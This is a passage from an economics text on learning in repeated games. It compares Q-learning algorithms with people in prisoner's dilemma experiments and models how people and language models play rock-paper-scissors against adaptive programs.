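That last term is the main difference from Roth-Erev learning. The algorithm values an action at its immediate payoff plus an estimate of later payoffs. Suppose mutual cooperation pays 40, mutual defection pays 25, a lone defector gets 50 and c is 0.9. If one defection ends cooperation for good, mutual defection from the next round on is worth 25/(1 − 0.9) = 250. Defecting is therefore worth 50 + 0.9 × 250 = 275, while continued cooperation is worth 40/(1 − 0.9) = 400. A Roth-Erev learner who scores single actions compares only the immediate payoffs, 50 for defecting and 40 for cooperating.

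Q-learning also averages instead of summing, so with a constant α its learning never slows down the way Roth-Erev learning does. It normally takes the action with the highest score, but explores by choosing at random with a probability that shrinks over time. The version economists usually study updates only the score of the action it took, so it ignores foregone payoffs.

Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Cooperation*, compared pairs of Q-learning algorithms with people in twelve versions of the prisoner's dilemma. In every version, a lone defector earned 50, a lone cooperator 12 and two defectors 25 each. The reward for mutual cooperation was 32, 40 or 48, and c ranged from 0.5 to 0.95. They ran four versions with 240 new participants and took the human data for the other eight from earlier experiments. For each version, they trained 1,000 pairs of algorithms until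 neither algorithm in a pair had changed its strategy for 100 million rounds, or until the pair had played a billion rounds. The table gives the percentage of cooperative choices, first for people and then for the algorithms.

| Continuation probability | Reward 32 | Reward 40 | Reward 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 8 and 0 | 21 and 0 | 45 and 3 |
| 0.75 | 19 and 0 | 60 and 0 | 68 and 31 |
| 0.90 | 36 and 9 | 80 and 39 | 89 and 66 |
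| 0.95 | 52 and 38 | 83 and 55 | 88 and 60 |

People cooperated more than the algorithms in every version, and significantly more in eight of them. A gap of 41 points at c = 0.9 with a reward of 40 was not significant, with only six independent groups of people in that version and algorithms that varied greatly from pair to pair. People and algorithms responded to incentives in much the same way. For example, both cooperated slightly less when c rose from 0.9 to 0.95 with a reward of 48.

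The ranking can change with how much the algorithms explore during training. With far more exploration, they cooperated slightly more than people when c was 0.95 and the reward was 40 or 48. In most other versions, the extra exploration made them cooperate less or left them not cooperating at all.

Humans and algorithms also cooperated in different ways. When c was at least 0.9 and the reward at least 40, tit-for-tat and grim trigger accounted for 83 to 95 per cent of the human strategies that Kasberger and colleagues estimated. The algorithms often learned win-stay, lose-shift, which means cooperating only if both players did the same thing in the previous round. Many others learned to cooperate only if both players had just defected. Two algorithms using this strategy alternate forever between mutual cooperation and mutual defection.

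The pattern can start by accident. While both algorithms are defecting, their scores for defecting after mutual defection may fall below their initial scores for cooperating in that situation. If both switch to cooperating at about the same time, each earns the reward for mutual cooperation, which reinforces cooperating. Exploration then fades before either learns that it could exploit the other.

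This strategy disappeared when Kasberger and colleagues moved the algorithms between partners in groups of ten, to make the matching more like that of a human experiment. Grim trigger became the main cooperative strategy, and cooperation fell below 10 per cent except when c was 0.95 and the reward was 40 or 48. So what Q-learners learn about reciprocity depends heavily on whether they keep the same partner.

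The comparison shows that learning from one's own payoffs can produce punishment and forgiveness if the learner keeps track of the previous round and takes later payoffs into account, though the strategies learned this way often differ from the ones people use. It does not test whether Q-learning describes how laboratory subjects learn, because Kasberger and colleagues examined the algorithms' behavior after training, whereas the human figures include all the early mistakes. People also arrive in the laboratory with a lifetime of experience of cooperation.

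### Playing against programs

When two people play each other, it is hard to tell how much one has learned about the other, because both keep changing how they play. Replacing one player with a program solves this. Shachat and Swarthout used programs that ran learning rules estimated from human play, which show how people respond to a learner. A program with a simple fixed pattern can show more precisely which patterns people can detect.

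Brockbank and Vul (2024) collected data from 411 people, who made 129,087 choices in 300-round games of rock-paper-scissors against one of 15 programs. A win earned 3 points, a tie 0 and a loss −1. Seven of the programs followed a fixed pattern 90 per cent of the time, such as playing whatever would beat their own previous move. The other eight counted patterns in the player's moves, predicted the next one and played the move that beats it. Anyone who worked out a program's rule could win most of the time.

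People did well against the simple patterns, though they needed time to find them. They won about as often as by chance against more complicated fixed patterns. The two hardest adaptive programs beat people, holding their win rate below the one third that random play would guarantee.

Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, used these data to compare several models of how people learn. One was a history-dependent version of sophisticated EWA, which keeps separate attractions for every possible combination of the two players' last two moves, and a second set to forecast the opponent. Another was a neural network. A third kind came from a search program that had a language model write and revise thousands of lines of candidate code, and kept the models that were simple and predicted well.

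Wang and colleagues scored each model by the probability it typically gave to the player's actual choice. Equilibrium scores 1/3 because it predicts that every move is equally likely. All three kinds of learning model did substantially better. The discovered models predicted people's choices significantly better than history-dependent EWA (p < 0.001) and about as well as the neural network, which is much harder to interpret.

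EWA's poor results may be only weak evidence against its basic idea. With three moves per player, two rounds have 81 possible histories, so in a 300-round game a player meets each history fewer than four times on average. The model has little chance to learn anything if its attractions start from scratch for each history.

### What the discovered models contain

For each set of data, Wang and colleagues examined the simplest model that predicted almost as well as the best one. The model for people combines two familiar parts, value learning and a model of the opponent. Value learning gives each move a value, which depends on the player's own previous move and on what the opponent tends to do, and adjusts the value of the chosen move towards the payoff received. The opponent model records how often the opponent has recently played rock, paper and scissors. The overall model also includes a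 tendency to repeat the last move.

They did the same for four language models from Google and OpenAI, which played 20 games against each program. The models played in November and December 2025, so newer ones may play differently. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT 5.1 won more often than people, mainly because they found the patterns sooner. The smaller GPT OSS 120B did worse as the game went on.

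The model that the search found for Gemini 2.5 Pro uses hypothetical reinforcement, unlike the one for people. If a player chooses rock and loses to paper, the human model moves the value of rock towards −1 and only fades the other values a little. The Gemini model also moves the value of scissors towards the 3 points it would have won, and the value of paper towards the zero of a tie, at a rate that Wang and colleagues estimated separately. It also records which move tends to follow the opponent's previous move, not just how often the opponent plays each one, so it can detect a cycle from rock to paper to scissors even when each move is played a third of the time.

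The human model forecasts the opponent's move and favours the best response to it. Camerer and Ho showed that responding to past frequencies is equivalent to giving foregone payoffs full weight, so the model combines the two kinds of learning in another form, and we can't infer that people ignore foregone payoffs. Wang and colleagues treat the models as hypotheses that predict well, not as established descriptions of how people think.

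Some problems with earlier comparisons also remain. The learning models predicted each choice from the player's actual past choices and used one set of parameters for everyone, so differences between people could look like a tendency to repeat moves. Language models also received the complete record of the game with every request, whereas people saw the result of each round and had to remember the earlier ones.

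All five discovered models value a move only by its payoff in the current round and assume that the opponent does not learn. Playing this way was a serious mistake against the adaptive programs, because a player who understood that the program was learning from her could have repeated a pattern until the program predicted it, and then played the move that beats its reply.
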